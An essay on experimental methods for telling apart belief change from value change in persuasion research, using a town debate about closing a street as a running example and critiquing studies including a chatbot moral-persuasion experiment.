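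Some beliefs matter much more to an attitude than others. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports experiments on this with two large online samples. The researchers used language models to elicit people's deeply held political attitudes and the focal beliefs behind them. They then randomly assigned each participant to read a factual argument against a focal belief, a factual argument against a distal belief (one relevant to the attitude but not mentioned by the participant), or a placebo text. Both kinds of argument weakened the targeted beliefs, and the effects persisted after one week. But the arguments against focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and for longer.

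This may explain why fact-checks often correct people's beliefs without much effect on their attitudes. For the same reason, a list of only distal beliefs can mislead researchers. If an argument weakens a listed belief and the attitude stays the same, they may conclude that facts don't matter to the person. If the argument instead weakens a focal belief that isn't on the list, the attitude changes for no apparent reason, and they may attribute the change to values.

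Focal and distal beliefs could also differ in other ways. For example, people might name the beliefs that involve the most serious harms. Still, the results suggest that people have some idea which of their beliefs matter to their attitudes, so it is worth asking them.

Measuring beliefs about every claim in a message may not be enough, because a message can also change beliefs it does not target. Health campaign planners often look for the beliefs most closely associated with people's intentions and write messages about them. Lee, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Validity of an Empirical Approach for Selecting Promising Message Topics*, compared messages about these "promising" beliefs with messages about less promising ones. Contrary to their expectations, all the messages strengthened people's intentions. The promising messages did so by changing the beliefs they targeted,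 but the less promising messages also worked by changing promising beliefs that they did not target.

Lee and colleagues would have missed this if they had measured only the targeted beliefs. Their explanation relies on a mediation analysis, which requires further assumptions, but people plausibly draw conclusions that a message never mentions. For example, an argument about exhaust fumes might lead the judge to imagine the street without cars, and so to expect less noise and fewer injuries too.

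Researchers also tend to forget beliefs that aren't about the policy's consequences, such as trust in the speaker. A judge who decides that a debater is honest may accept many of his claims at once. One way to measure trust is to ask the judge how many of the debater's claims, out of ten, a traffic engineer would find correct. The importance of trust seems to vary. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a study in which 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after talking to ChatGPT, apparently without finding it especially credible. But in Chong and Druckman's experiments with newspapers, credibility made a large difference.

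Beliefs about what other people think are also easy to overlook. If the judge hears that most residents want the closure, she may support it because she expects a popular plan to last, or because she doesn't want to be the only one against it. Her estimate of the percentage of residents who support it is a factual belief that a poll could check. Researchers should also ask how likely she thinks the town would be to enforce the closure.

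### Checking what changed

Recall questions test whether the judge took in the argument, for example by asking how large a fall in pollution the debater's study found. If she remembers the figure but her probability hasn't changed, she probably considered the argument and rejected it. If she remembers nothing, she may not have paid attention. If her probability changed a lot but she remembers none of the evidence, she may have trusted the speaker or been supporting a side, though people also forget evidence that convinced them.

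A follow-up after a week or more helps distinguish a change of belief from a temporary wish to go along with the speaker. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used distractor questions and several measures immediately after the conversation but had no follow-up, so its results can't separate the two. The control group needs to answer the follow-up too. In Graham's study, predictions of specific statistics were less stable over time than answers to "How is the economy doing?", which suggests that the precise questions recommended here will produce noisier answers. That noise can also bias later regressions.

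Researchers can also ask the judge what, if anything, changed her mind. Someone who doesn't know which argument she heard should classify her answer, and should not take it entirely at face value, because people often give a respectable reason instead of the real one. But if several judges mention ambulances, which were not on the list, the researchers have probably found a belief they failed to measure. They can still ask about it in the follow-up and compare the answers with the control group's.

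## Measuring values before and after

A judge who leaves a debate with the same expectations but a different verdict may have changed her values. To do more than guess, researchers need to ask about her values before and after the debate, and have a control group answer the same questions. They can ask what matters to her in general, how good or bad she finds each consequence of closing the street, how much of one consequence she would give up for another, or what she would decide if the facts were settled.

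### General value questionnaires

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) presents four questionnaires that measure ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. The newest has 57 items and can also measure 19 narrower values, such as protecting nature. A typical item for conformity is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Participants say how much the person described is like them.

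The items deliberately omit context because Schwartz's theory treats values as holding across situations. The items are therefore a poor fit for a debate about one street, since a judge can come to care much more about the air outside the town hall without feeling any more like a person who loves nature. Schwartz acknowledges that people's priorities in a particular setting may differ from their general ones, and says researchers can reword the instructions to ask about that setting.

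The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One purity item, for example, asks whether people should avoid disgusting acts even when nobody is harmed. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues report that answers to items on the same foundation often correlate too weakly to meet the usual standard, especially in more diverse samples. The original version also gives fairness a single score, although people who want equal shares can disagree sharply with people who want rewards to match effort. An argument for rewarding effort could raise a participant's answers to some fairness items and lower others, leaving the average unchanged. Atari and colleagues built a second version that measures support for equal shares and support for rewarding effort separately.

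A bad questionnaire can also make stable values look unstable. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues surveyed a sample of Australian twins in two rounds to test whether moral foundations are lasting traits, and concluded that they are not. According to a reply on the website for *The Righteous Mind*, Jonathan Haidt's book on moral psychology, the first round used an improvised and very short set of questions. If so, the two rounds hardly measured the same thing, and the data are not evidence about stability.

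### Rating each outcome

The expectancy-value formula needs a value for each consequence, and the most direct way to get one is to ask: "Suppose nitrogen dioxide outside the town hall fell by 20% and nothing else in the town changed. How good or bad would that be, from −10 to +10?" The judge is told to assume the fall, so they don't have to consider how likely it is.

The ratings have no fixed unit. If a judge rates cleaner air at 5 and lost trade at −5 before the debate, and 8 and −8 afterwards, she may care more about the whole matter, or she may just be using more of the scale. Her verdict would be the same either way, because multiplying every value by the same positive number never changes which side of zero the score falls on. She can also rate everything as important without having to rate anything else lower, and a rating that starts at 10 can't rise (a ceiling effect). Schwartz says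 of his own scales that rating shows the absolute importance of each value, while ranking shows its relative importance, which is usually what researchers want because most decisions favor some values over others.

### Making people choose

Trade-off questions measure relative value by making the judge give something up. The simplest is a forced choice, such as "Would you rather have 20% cleaner air on the main street and 10% lower sales in its shops, or leave both as they are?" Researchers raise or lower the sales figure until she finds the options equally good. If that happens at 10% before the debate and at 15% after it, she now values the cleaner air 50% more, measured in lost sales. This measure doesn't depend on how she uses a rating scale. But it can't show whether she came to care more about air or less about shops, so researchers need a third outcome to compare both with.

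In a budget question, the judge might divide $100,000 among cleaner air, help for shops and safer crossings. Such questions are easy to answer, but the answers are hard to interpret because the best division depends on what the money would buy. A judge who learns that planting hedges cleans the air cheaply may change her budget without changing her values. In Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment, donations changed when people's factual beliefs did. Stating what each $10,000 would achieve reduces this problem.

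In a conjoint design, participants choose repeatedly between two plans whose features the researchers vary at random. Suppose that adding 20% cleaner air to a plan raises the share of people who choose it by 12 percentage points, and adding a 10% loss of sales lowers it by 8. If the effects grow in proportion, the cleaner air is worth a 15% loss of sales. Careless answers shrink both effects, so the ratio is fairly robust to them. But the method needs many choices and normally gives an average for a group, so it is better for comparing judges who heard different debates than for explaining one judge's verdict. Participants may also assume features that the researchers left out, such as fewer parking spaces when they read "20% cleaner air".

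People's answers to hard trade-offs also change without any persuasion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated whether that person should do it on a seven-point scale, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the individual ratings changed, and in one dilemma a fifth of the participants switched sides. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found the items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to be about as unstable, so the changes are probably not due only to the dilemmas setting one moral concern against another.

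### Questions that settle the facts

A conditional question specifies what the judge should assume: "Suppose it were proven that closing the street would make the air 20% cleaner and cost the shops a tenth of their sales. How strongly would you support or oppose closing it?" These assumptions set both likelihoods in the formula to 1, so the judge's score before the debate is 5 − 5 = 0. If the debate only convinced her that cleaner air was more likely, her answer should still be 0. If it doubled the value she puts on cleaner air, her answer should be 10 − 5 = 5. The two judges in the first section, who gave identical verdicts, would therefore answer this question differently.

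The best-known use of such questions concerns the death penalty. *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (Ellsworth and Ross, 1983) surveyed 500 Northern California residents, of whom 58.8% favored the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Respondents knew little about the relevant facts, and they indicated that their attitude would stay the same if they were wrong about deterrence. They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude doesn't stem from a set of reasoned beliefs and may be an emotional expression of how people see themselves politically. *Hardening of the Attitudes* (Gross and Ellsworth, 1994) reviewed two decades of research and found the same pattern.

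Other facts do seem to matter. The Death Penalty Information Center's *PUBLIC OPINION* (2025) describes a Harris poll from December 2003 in which 69% supported the death penalty. Only 37% said they would still support it if they believed that a substantial number of innocent people were convicted of murder. In the same poll, 41% thought the death penalty deterred crime, so at least 28% supported it without believing in deterrence. Ellsworth and Ross seem to have asked about a belief that many people's support didn't depend on, so their result is much weaker evidence about whether facts in general matter to people's views on the death penalty.

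Asking people whether a fact would change their minds can also produce misleading answers. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, discuss a poll of Alabama voters taken after several women accused the Senate candidate Roy Moore of sexual misconduct. When asked whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, 29% said more likely. Hardly anyone can have liked him better for being accused. Graham and Coppock argue that these voters were reporting that they supported Moore, since the question gave them no other way to say so. Similarly, a supporter of the death penalty who says that new facts about deterrence wouldn't change her mind may only be reporting that she supports it.

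Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their level of support under each set of facts and having the researcher calculate the difference. People are still sometimes wrong about what they would think if they knew something different. This is less of a problem for measuring a change in values, because a judge who makes the same mistake before and after the debate will still show the right change.

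It matters more if she doesn't accept the stipulated facts. A famous story in moral psychology describes a brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, and stipulates that no harm follows. Many people call this wrong but struggle to say why, which some psychologists took as proof that moral judgments don't rest on reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenge that reading, partly because many participants don't believe the act was harmless. The street question has a similar weakness because it fixes air and trade but leaves road injuries open. A new belief about injuries would raise the judge's answer even if her values stayed the same. Researchers can add "and had no other effects", but she may not be able to imagine that.

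### Where values and beliefs run together

People want many things only for what they lead to. Suppose a judge rates "fewer cars on the main street" at 5. She values quiet streets in themselves at 1, and the other 4 come from her belief that fewer cars would have a 0.5 chance of reducing childhood asthma, which she values at 8. If a debater persuades her that traffic doesn't affect asthma in the town, her rating drops to 1. The drop could be mistaken for a change in values, although she still values quiet streets at 1 and reducing asthma at 8.

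Cleaner air is partly a means to better health, so the running example has this flaw too. Researchers can ask the judge why an outcome matters, and then whether she would still want it if it did not lead to the thing she names. They should repeat this until she has no further reason. Her final answer belongs on the list of values, and the steps leading to it on the list of beliefs. Participants will probably tolerate only two or three steps.

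Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. If a judge agrees after a debate that the closure would be "cruel to shopkeepers", she may have learned something about their finances or come to sympathize with them more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to argue that facts and values don't divide cleanly. A historian can use it just to describe a ruler, while a parent can use it to condemn a teacher. Defining cruelty as causing great suffering doesn't isolate the factual part, because surgeons before anesthesia caused great suffering without usually being cruel. Putnam thought that nobody could say which acts count as cruel without sharing, or at least imagining, the moral outlook behind the word. He also pointed out that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they decide which theories to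 believe.

Putnam objected to treating the division between beliefs and values as absolute, but he allowed that the distinction could be useful for particular purposes. If he is right, no list of questions will sort everything in a judge's mind into one or the other, but an experiment needs only two sets of questions whose answers respond differently to the same message. New traffic measurements should change the probability the judge assigns to cleaner air and leave her rating of cleaner air roughly where it was, and a moral appeal should do the reverse. Answers to a question about cruelty would probably change in both cases, which is a good reason to leave it out. If no wording of the questions produced different responses, the distinction would be useless in that experiment, even if it were philosophically sound.

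Weights are a more practical difficulty. If only a weight changes, the judge's verdict can change while she goes on rating cleaner air at 5. Here is how the questions should respond if they work as intended:

| Question | Only a belief changed | Only a value changed | Only a weight changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is cleaner air? | moves | stays | stays |
| How good would cleaner air be? | stays | moves | stays |
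| How many lost sales is it worth in this decision? | stays | moves | moves |
| Would you close the street if the facts were settled? | stays | moves | moves |

A researcher who asks only conditional questions will therefore count changes in weight as changes in value. The outcome rating separates the two, although a judge who has just heard a speech about air quality may rate it higher only because it is on her mind. A second trade-off question about a different decision, such as the ban on wood stoves, is a useful check, because a weight that applies only to the street shouldn't affect her answer.

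### A chatbot that changed moral ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight one-sentence scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each scenario, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated it again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to shift the participant's rating. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios once more after 14 to 16 days.

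The chatbot's instructions set the direction of persuasion. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness. It chose at random when the rating was exactly 5. These are the average immorality ratings of the 26 participants who experienced both directions and returned for the follow-up:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
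|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The punishment ratings were less consistent. Overall, they shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversation, but the shift was gone two weeks later. The push for leniency never changed them significantly, and the push for strictness raised them significantly only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and because punishment is a separate kind of judgment.

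The chatbot's instructions, which the paper prints in full, suggest that participants may have changed their factual beliefs as well as, or instead of, the moral values that the title says changed. To lower a rating, the chatbot was to bring up motives, pressure, missing information and whether the consequences were reversible. To raise one, it was to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and alternatives that the person had neglected. Most of these are facts about the case, and a one-sentence scenario leaves nearly all of them open. A participant who decided that the manager's relative had been ill, or that nobody else wanted the job, would be judging a different promotion by the same standards. A few of the suggested points, such as the duties that come with a role, are closer to values, so both kinds of change may have happened, but the ratings can't show how much of each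 there was.

Teng and colleagues also chose scenarios that a pilot group had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction. The pilot group's confidence in those ratings averaged between about 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Choosing these scenarios was a sensible way to detect persuasion, but such loosely held opinions are an odd test of whether a chatbot can change people's "core moral values".

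Regression to the mean could also explain some of the change. An unusually high or low rating is often partly due to chance, such as a passing mood or a slip of attention, so a second rating of the same thing tends to be closer to the average. The chatbot pushed every high rating down and every low rating up, the same directions they would have drifted without it. The average change in the neutral conversations doesn't correct for this, because it combines high and low ratings whose drifts cancel out.

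By a rough calculation, drift toward the average could explain much of the change that Teng and colleagues observed. Assume that ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.66, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, and that the average rating is 5.4. With no persuasion at all, ratings that start at 7.49 should then drift down to 5.4 + 0.66 × 2.09 = 6.78, a bigger fall than the observed one. Ratings that start at 3.19 should drift up to about 3.94, which would account for half of the observed rise. The true correlation for these scenarios could well be higher, which would make the drift smaller.

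Teng and colleagues anticipated the objection in a supplementary analysis, which divided the scenarios from the neutral conversations into those that participants first rated above 5 and those they rated below 5. The ratings that the chatbot tried to shift changed significantly over the five minutes, but neither group of neutral ratings did. This is a good reply for the immediate effect. People can remember a number for five minutes, so their ratings had little time to drift.

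The reply is much weaker for the two-week effect. By the follow-up, the untreated ratings that began above 5 had fallen significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, while the ratings pushed towards leniency had stayed at their new level. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the untreated ratings fell while the others did not change, the gap between them was closing. The supplementary analysis does not compare the two groups' total changes from the first rating to the last, which is the comparison that matters. The abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks is also doubtful, because the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

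Better versions of the experiment would not be hard to run. If the researchers chose the direction of persuasion at random, regression to the mean would affect both groups equally and cancel out in the comparison. The control chatbot could discuss the scenario without taking a side, to show how five minutes of thinking about it affects ratings. The scenarios could state the facts that the chatbot is likely to bring up, or participants could say what they had assumed each time they gave a rating.

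### Changes too small for a questionnaire

Giving the Hong Kong participants a general value questionnaire before and after the experiment could help test whether their core values changed. A clear shift would be strong evidence that they did, but unchanged scores would prove very little, because a general questionnaire can easily miss a real change in one narrow value.

Suppose a debate makes people care more about clean air in their town. The researchers use a six-item scale, and only one item is close enough to the subject to measure the change. Answers to that item rise by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for a persuasion experiment, and answers to the other five stay the same. The six-item average then rises by 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083 of an item's standard deviation.

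Averaging also reduces the noise, but not by nearly as much. If the items correlate with each other at 0.28, which gives the scale an internal consistency of 0.7, the conventional minimum, the standard deviation of the average is

√[(1 + 5 × 0.28) / 6] = 0.63

so the effect on the scale is 0.083/0.63, or about 0.13 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 15.7/d² people.

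| Measure | Effect | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 63 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one relevant item | 0.50 | 63 | 80% |
| The six-item scale | 0.13 | about 900 | 11% |

If scores correlate at 0.7 between rounds, adjusting for people's first answers cuts the sample needed for each measure by about half, to around 460 people for the scale. A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study in which the correlations for its five scales ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, and another in which they ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. The example also assumes, generously, that one of the items is relevant. If none is, the expected effect is zero and a larger sample won't help.

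Reporting a confidence interval makes the problem visible. With 63 people per group and no adjustment for first answers, an estimate of exactly zero on the six-item scale would have a 95% interval of about ±0.35 standard deviations. If answers to only one item can change, that interval is wide enough to include a change of 1.3 standard deviations on that item, more than twice the large effect assumed at the start.

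## How beliefs and values change each other

Researchers can misread a debate even when they ask good questions about both beliefs and values, because a change in one can cause a change in the other. Suppose a debater speaks about the town's duty to its children and never mentions a measurement. Afterward, the judge rates the value of cleaner air at 6 instead of 5, and she raises her estimate of the chance that the closure will produce it from 0.4 to 0.7. Both answers may be sincere. But a researcher who sees the higher estimate will probably conclude that the debater taught the judge something about air pollution, when he told her nothing about it.

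### Moral arguments that change factual beliefs

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often resolve moral conflicts by changing their factual beliefs. Someone who thinks the death penalty is wrong, but also that it saves lives, faces an uncomfortable choice. The choice disappears if she decides that it doesn't save lives.

One of their studies was a survey of 1,567 visitors to a psychology website. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, a news report on the research, participants rated how wrong four practices were even if they achieved their aims: capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, stem cell research, and the promotion of condoms in sex education. They then answered questions about each practice's likely drawbacks and benefits. The more they thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy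 and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were. The Cultural Cognition Project, in a commentary on the paper, notes that the link between moral and factual answers was stronger among conservatives but also significant among liberals.

This correlation doesn't show which came first. People who think condoms don't work might oppose condom education for that reason, and then struggle to answer a question that asks them to imagine that condoms do work. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, which Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants answered moral and factual questions about capital punishment before and after reading an essay arguing that it is either inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned its good or bad consequences. The essays changed participants' moral judgments, as intended, but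 also their factual beliefs. Those who read that capital punishment is wrong came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read that it is right changed both beliefs in the opposite direction.

It is hard to write an essay with no factual implications at all. *How do we make moral judgments*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes essays of this kind, citing a 2012 chapter by Ditto and Liu. The essay in favor of the death penalty discussed the importance of justice, portrayed murderers as subhuman monsters, and included the claim that only an execution gives families enough closure, which is a claim about consequences. A reader who pictures the condemned as monsters may also assume that fewer of them are innocent. Yet nothing in the article's description of the essay bears on whether executions deter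 crime, and readers' beliefs about deterrence also changed.

Participants may also have said they expected less crime to show support for the side they had just read about, without really expecting it. Ellsworth and Ross found that people tend to endorse every reason on their own side of this issue. The danger for a persuasion researcher is the same either way, because the belief score rises after a message that contained no evidence.

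Moral judgments seem to affect other factual judgments as well. In a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke, which Liu and colleagues recount, people read about a young man who had a traffic accident while rushing home. They considered him more of a cause of the accident if he was rushing to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide their anniversary present. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* reports that people rated morally offensive research findings less plausible than neutral ones (3.25 versus 3.62 on average, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). That result is weaker evidence, because the offensive findings may have been less plausible for other reasons, whereas the accident in Alicke's experiment was the same in both versions.

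Asking judges to be honest won't necessarily help. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* describes three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence didn't support. A judge who thinks this way can report her belief truthfully and see nothing wrong with how she formed it.

### The pull towards coherence

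The usual explanation is that people adjust their beliefs, values and conclusions until they fit together. The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published the best-known experiments on this in 1999. They gave participants an invented lawsuit in which a software company sued an investor for posting a damaging message about it online. Some of the disputed points were factual, such as whether the message had caused the company's troubles. Others concerned principles or analogies, such as whether the law should treat the internet like a newspaper.

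Participants rated points of this kind before they saw the case, and their answers were largely unrelated to one another. After deciding the case, they rated the points again, and those who had found for the investor now tended to take his side on nearly everything. Holyoak and Simon also varied what participants learned about the investor's character. This affected both the verdicts and participants' views on points with no logical connection to his character, including the newspaper analogy.

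Holyoak and Simon model this as a network of beliefs and principles, each of which supports some of the others and conflicts with the rest. When one grows stronger, those that support the same conclusion also grow stronger and those that oppose it grow weaker. These changes spread until the network is stable. In the street example, a judge who comes to care more about clean air favours the closure more, and is then more inclined to accept a forecast of cleaner air and to doubt a forecast of lost trade.

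Later experiments by Simon, Holyoak and colleagues found that people's answers begin to shift before they commit to a verdict. Asking about beliefs first might discourage people from inventing reasons for a verdict they have already announced, but it would not prevent this earlier shift.

In the network, beliefs and values can influence each other in any direction. Liu and colleagues expect people to adjust mostly their beliefs about costs and benefits, because moral intuitions are hard to change. If they are right, moral arguments will shift responses on belief measures more than factual arguments shift responses on value measures.

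### When the questions themselves change beliefs

A survey can produce some of this alignment without any persuasion. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, ran an online experiment in January 2020 with 1,863 Americans in several groups. One group of 375 answered only factual questions before a final task about donations. Another group of 385 first said how much they agreed with six moral statements, then answered the same factual questions. The topics were migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. Here are three of the pairs, the first slightly reworded:

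| Moral statement | Factual statement |
|---|---|
| Anyone should be free to move from one country to another. | Every country's economy gains when workers can move freely. |
| It is wrong to eat animals. | Animals feel less pain than humans. |
| Prostitution should be illegal. | Human trafficking is facilitated by liberal prostitution laws. |

Participants rated how likely each factual statement was to be true, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The overall distributions of these answers did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.09). However, Barron and colleagues also compared people on the political left and right, and here the order of the questions did matter. These averages follow from their regression, with answers coded so that a higher number supports the moral position more typical of the left:

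| | Right | Left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | 3.325 | 3.594 | 0.269 |
| Moral questions first | 3.201 | 3.669 | 0.468 |

Both sides moved towards the beliefs typical of their own political camp, and the gap between them grew by 0.199 points, or about three-quarters of its original size. These opposite shifts nearly cancelled out in the overall average. The 95% confidence interval for the growth runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.33, so it is fairly clear that the gap grew, but not by how much.

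Barron and colleagues predicted in advance that the gap would grow, but they did not specify this regression. They asked about political position at the end, so the moral questions could have affected the answers. Results were similar using party affiliation and past votes, which the survey company had recorded separately for some participants. Contrary to a related prediction, beliefs did not polarize more on the topics where people's values differed most.

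The factual questions were unpaid and had no settled answers, so cheerleading could explain the result here too. Barron and colleagues argue that participants answered honestly. Among other evidence, they point out that answers did not change when participants were about to choose whether to give money to charity, or when they had a chance to influence someone else's donation. But asking people whether abortion should be legal could easily make them want to support their side. The moral questions also had no substantial effect on how much participants donated, as one would expect if the changes in belief were shallow.

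This experiment made people think about the values they already held but did not try to change them, so it doesn't show how far a belief moves when a debater changes a value. Its main lesson for persuasion researchers is that the order of questions in a questionnaire can apparently matter as much as a weak message. Each side moved by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes towards basic income by about 0.05, though the measures are different.

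If everyone answers the questions in the same order, this effect often cancels out, because it occurs in both the debate group and the control group. It doesn't cancel if the debate changes how people respond to the questions. A judge who has just heard a moving speech might use the value questions to declare a new commitment, then adjust her factual answers to match it. A control participant who read about gardening has no new commitment to declare, so the value questions would increase the apparent effect of the speech on beliefs.

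### When facts change values

A change in belief can also affect what people say they value. Barron, Becker and Huck (2022), in an earlier version of their paper, note that in any rational model beliefs would influence values and not the reverse. A reasonable person who learns that something causes harm should think worse of it, but thinking badly of it is not evidence that it causes harm.

*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* reports experiments on how beliefs about harm affect moral judgments. In one, 556 people read that using sleep aids either harms or helps others, then rated how morally good or bad it is to use them and how far they saw it as a moral issue at all. People moralized behavior more when they thought it was harmful. Miske (2019), in *Death Penalty Beliefs*, found that correcting people's misconceptions about the death penalty reduced their support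 for it.

Neither result shows that facts change values in the sense used here. Support for the death penalty is an attitude, so it should fall when people expect worse consequences. Someone who already disapproved of harming others, and now thinks that sleep aids harm others, will disapprove of sleep aids without caring more about harm. The moralization ratings are closer to a test of values, because they measure whether people connect their feelings about sleep aids to their sense of right and wrong, but a new belief about harm could raise these ratings too.

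Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, describe how meat-eating can become a moral issue for someone who connects it with a principle against harming animals. They suggest that facts alone are often not enough to cause this, and that an upsetting video of a factory farm may do more. They also cite research that followed people over time and found that strong emotions led to more moralization, which in turn led to stronger emotions. In this way, a value that began with a factual belief could, over time, outlast the belief.

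Researchers could test whether a changed value depends on a changed belief by withdrawing the fact that changed the belief. After a debater persuades the judge with an air-quality study, they would tell her that the study contained an error, then ask again how likely cleaner air is and how much she values it. If both answers return to their earlier levels, the higher value depended on the belief. If only the likelihood returns, she has kept a new value acquired from a false claim. The test is easiest with an invented town, where researchers can withdraw a fact without deceiving anyone about the real world. The test fails if she still half-believes the study, so researchers have to check the likelihood before they interpret the value.

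### Arranging the questions

Four changes to the design make it harder for one set of questions to affect the answers to another. The easiest is to randomize the order, so that half the judges answer the belief questions first and half answer the value questions first. This requires no extra participants if researchers only want to average over the two orders, but the average can still be distorted. Testing whether the debate's effect depends on the order requires many more people. If the debate moves beliefs by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with about 350 people, split between a debate group and a control group, has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the effects in the two orders takes four times as many people, or about 1,400, and detecting a difference of 0.15 takes about 5,600. A smaller experiment can use the answers to whichever questions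 came first as its main measure, which leaves half the sample for each set of questions.

Researchers can go further and randomly assign each judge to answer only the belief questions or only the value questions, so that neither set can affect the other. Each measure again has half the sample, which makes its confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide. A more serious problem is that no judge has both scores, so researchers can't calculate p × v for any individual, and multiplying the averages is not a good substitute. Suppose half the judges give cleaner air a likelihood of 0.8 and a value of 8, while the other half give it 0.2 and 2. The average contribution to their scores is (6.4 + 0.4)/2 = 3.4, but multiplying the average likelihood by the average value gives only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The difference of 0.9 is the covariance, which measures how much likelihood and value rise and fall together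 across people. Liu and Ditto's results suggest that they usually do, so it would be unwise to assume that the covariance is zero. Researchers can estimate it from a third group that answers both sets of questions, though the estimate may be inflated.

It also helps to have some judges give a verdict without answering either set of questions. Comparing their verdicts with the others' shows whether the questions changed the verdict, for example by reminding people of ambulances. There should be such a group both with and without the debate, because the questions might affect verdicts only after an argument. These groups can't show why a verdict changed, but without them the researchers may end up explaining a change that happens only when people fill in a questionnaire.

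The full design has five versions of the questionnaire: verdict only, beliefs only, values only, and both sets in either order. Each version needs a debate group and a control group, which makes ten groups. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, or 630 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations within each version would take about 3,900. Most researchers will have to drop part of this design, and I would drop one of the two orders before the verdict-only version.

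The last option is to separate the measurements in time, for example by asking about values a week before the debate and about beliefs just before it. People are then less likely to have their earlier answers in mind. But some won't come back (six of the 53 participants in the Hong Kong experiment missed the two-week follow-up), and a local news story can change everyone's expectations in the meantime. Delay after the debate is riskier, because if researchers measure beliefs immediately and values a week later, a value that changed briefly will look unchanged. They can avoid this by randomizing which set comes first.

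All four changes deal with questions that influence answers. They don't stop the debater's speech from changing both beliefs and values, and a long delay gives the judge more time to make them consistent with each other.

### Which change gets the credit

The judge who heard the speech about the town's children began with a score of −1. The new value alone would raise it to 0.4 × 6 − 3 = −0.6, and she would still oppose the closure. With the new likelihood as well, her score is 0.7 × 6 − 3 = +1.2, so she supports the closure. Her verdict would not have changed without the change in belief, which happened only because of the new value.

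One answer is that the moral argument changed the verdict, because the debater offered no evidence and everything that followed began with a change in what the judge cared about. On this view, researchers should randomly assign judges to hear either the speech or something neutral, and attribute the speech's whole effect on the verdict to the moral argument, including the part that came through changed beliefs. They can do this without knowing how beliefs and values influence each other, but they need to be sure that the speech contained no facts, and the essays on capital punishment show that this is hard.

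The other answer is that the belief is responsible, because the judge's support for the closure now depends on it. If an engineer convinced her that the true likelihood was 0.4, and her value stayed at 6, she would go back to opposing it. Testing this requires a second intervention, in which researchers give a random half of the persuaded judges an accurate forecast and see how many change their verdicts back. The usual mediation analysis can't replace this experiment, because when one mediator affects another, it can't separate their effects without further assumptions. Even the experiment might not settle the question, since a judge who still feels strongly about clean air may accept the forecast but keep supporting the closure because she has decided that the shops will be fine.

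The first answer is more useful for assessing the debater. By that standard he didn't inform the judge, even if 0.7 happened to be the right likelihood. The judge's answers to a belief questionnaire would suggest that he had. The second answer is more useful to a town that has to act on the verdict, because it identifies a mistake that somebody can still correct.

The two answers also differ when a changed belief leads to a changed value. Suppose a sound study raises the judge's likelihood, and she then comes to value clean air more for its own sake. If we trace the verdict to its origin, we credit the evidence, so the debate seems to have worked as intended. But she will still hold her new value when she considers the ban on wood stoves, and the town might want to know that before appointing her again.

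## Designing messages that change only one thing

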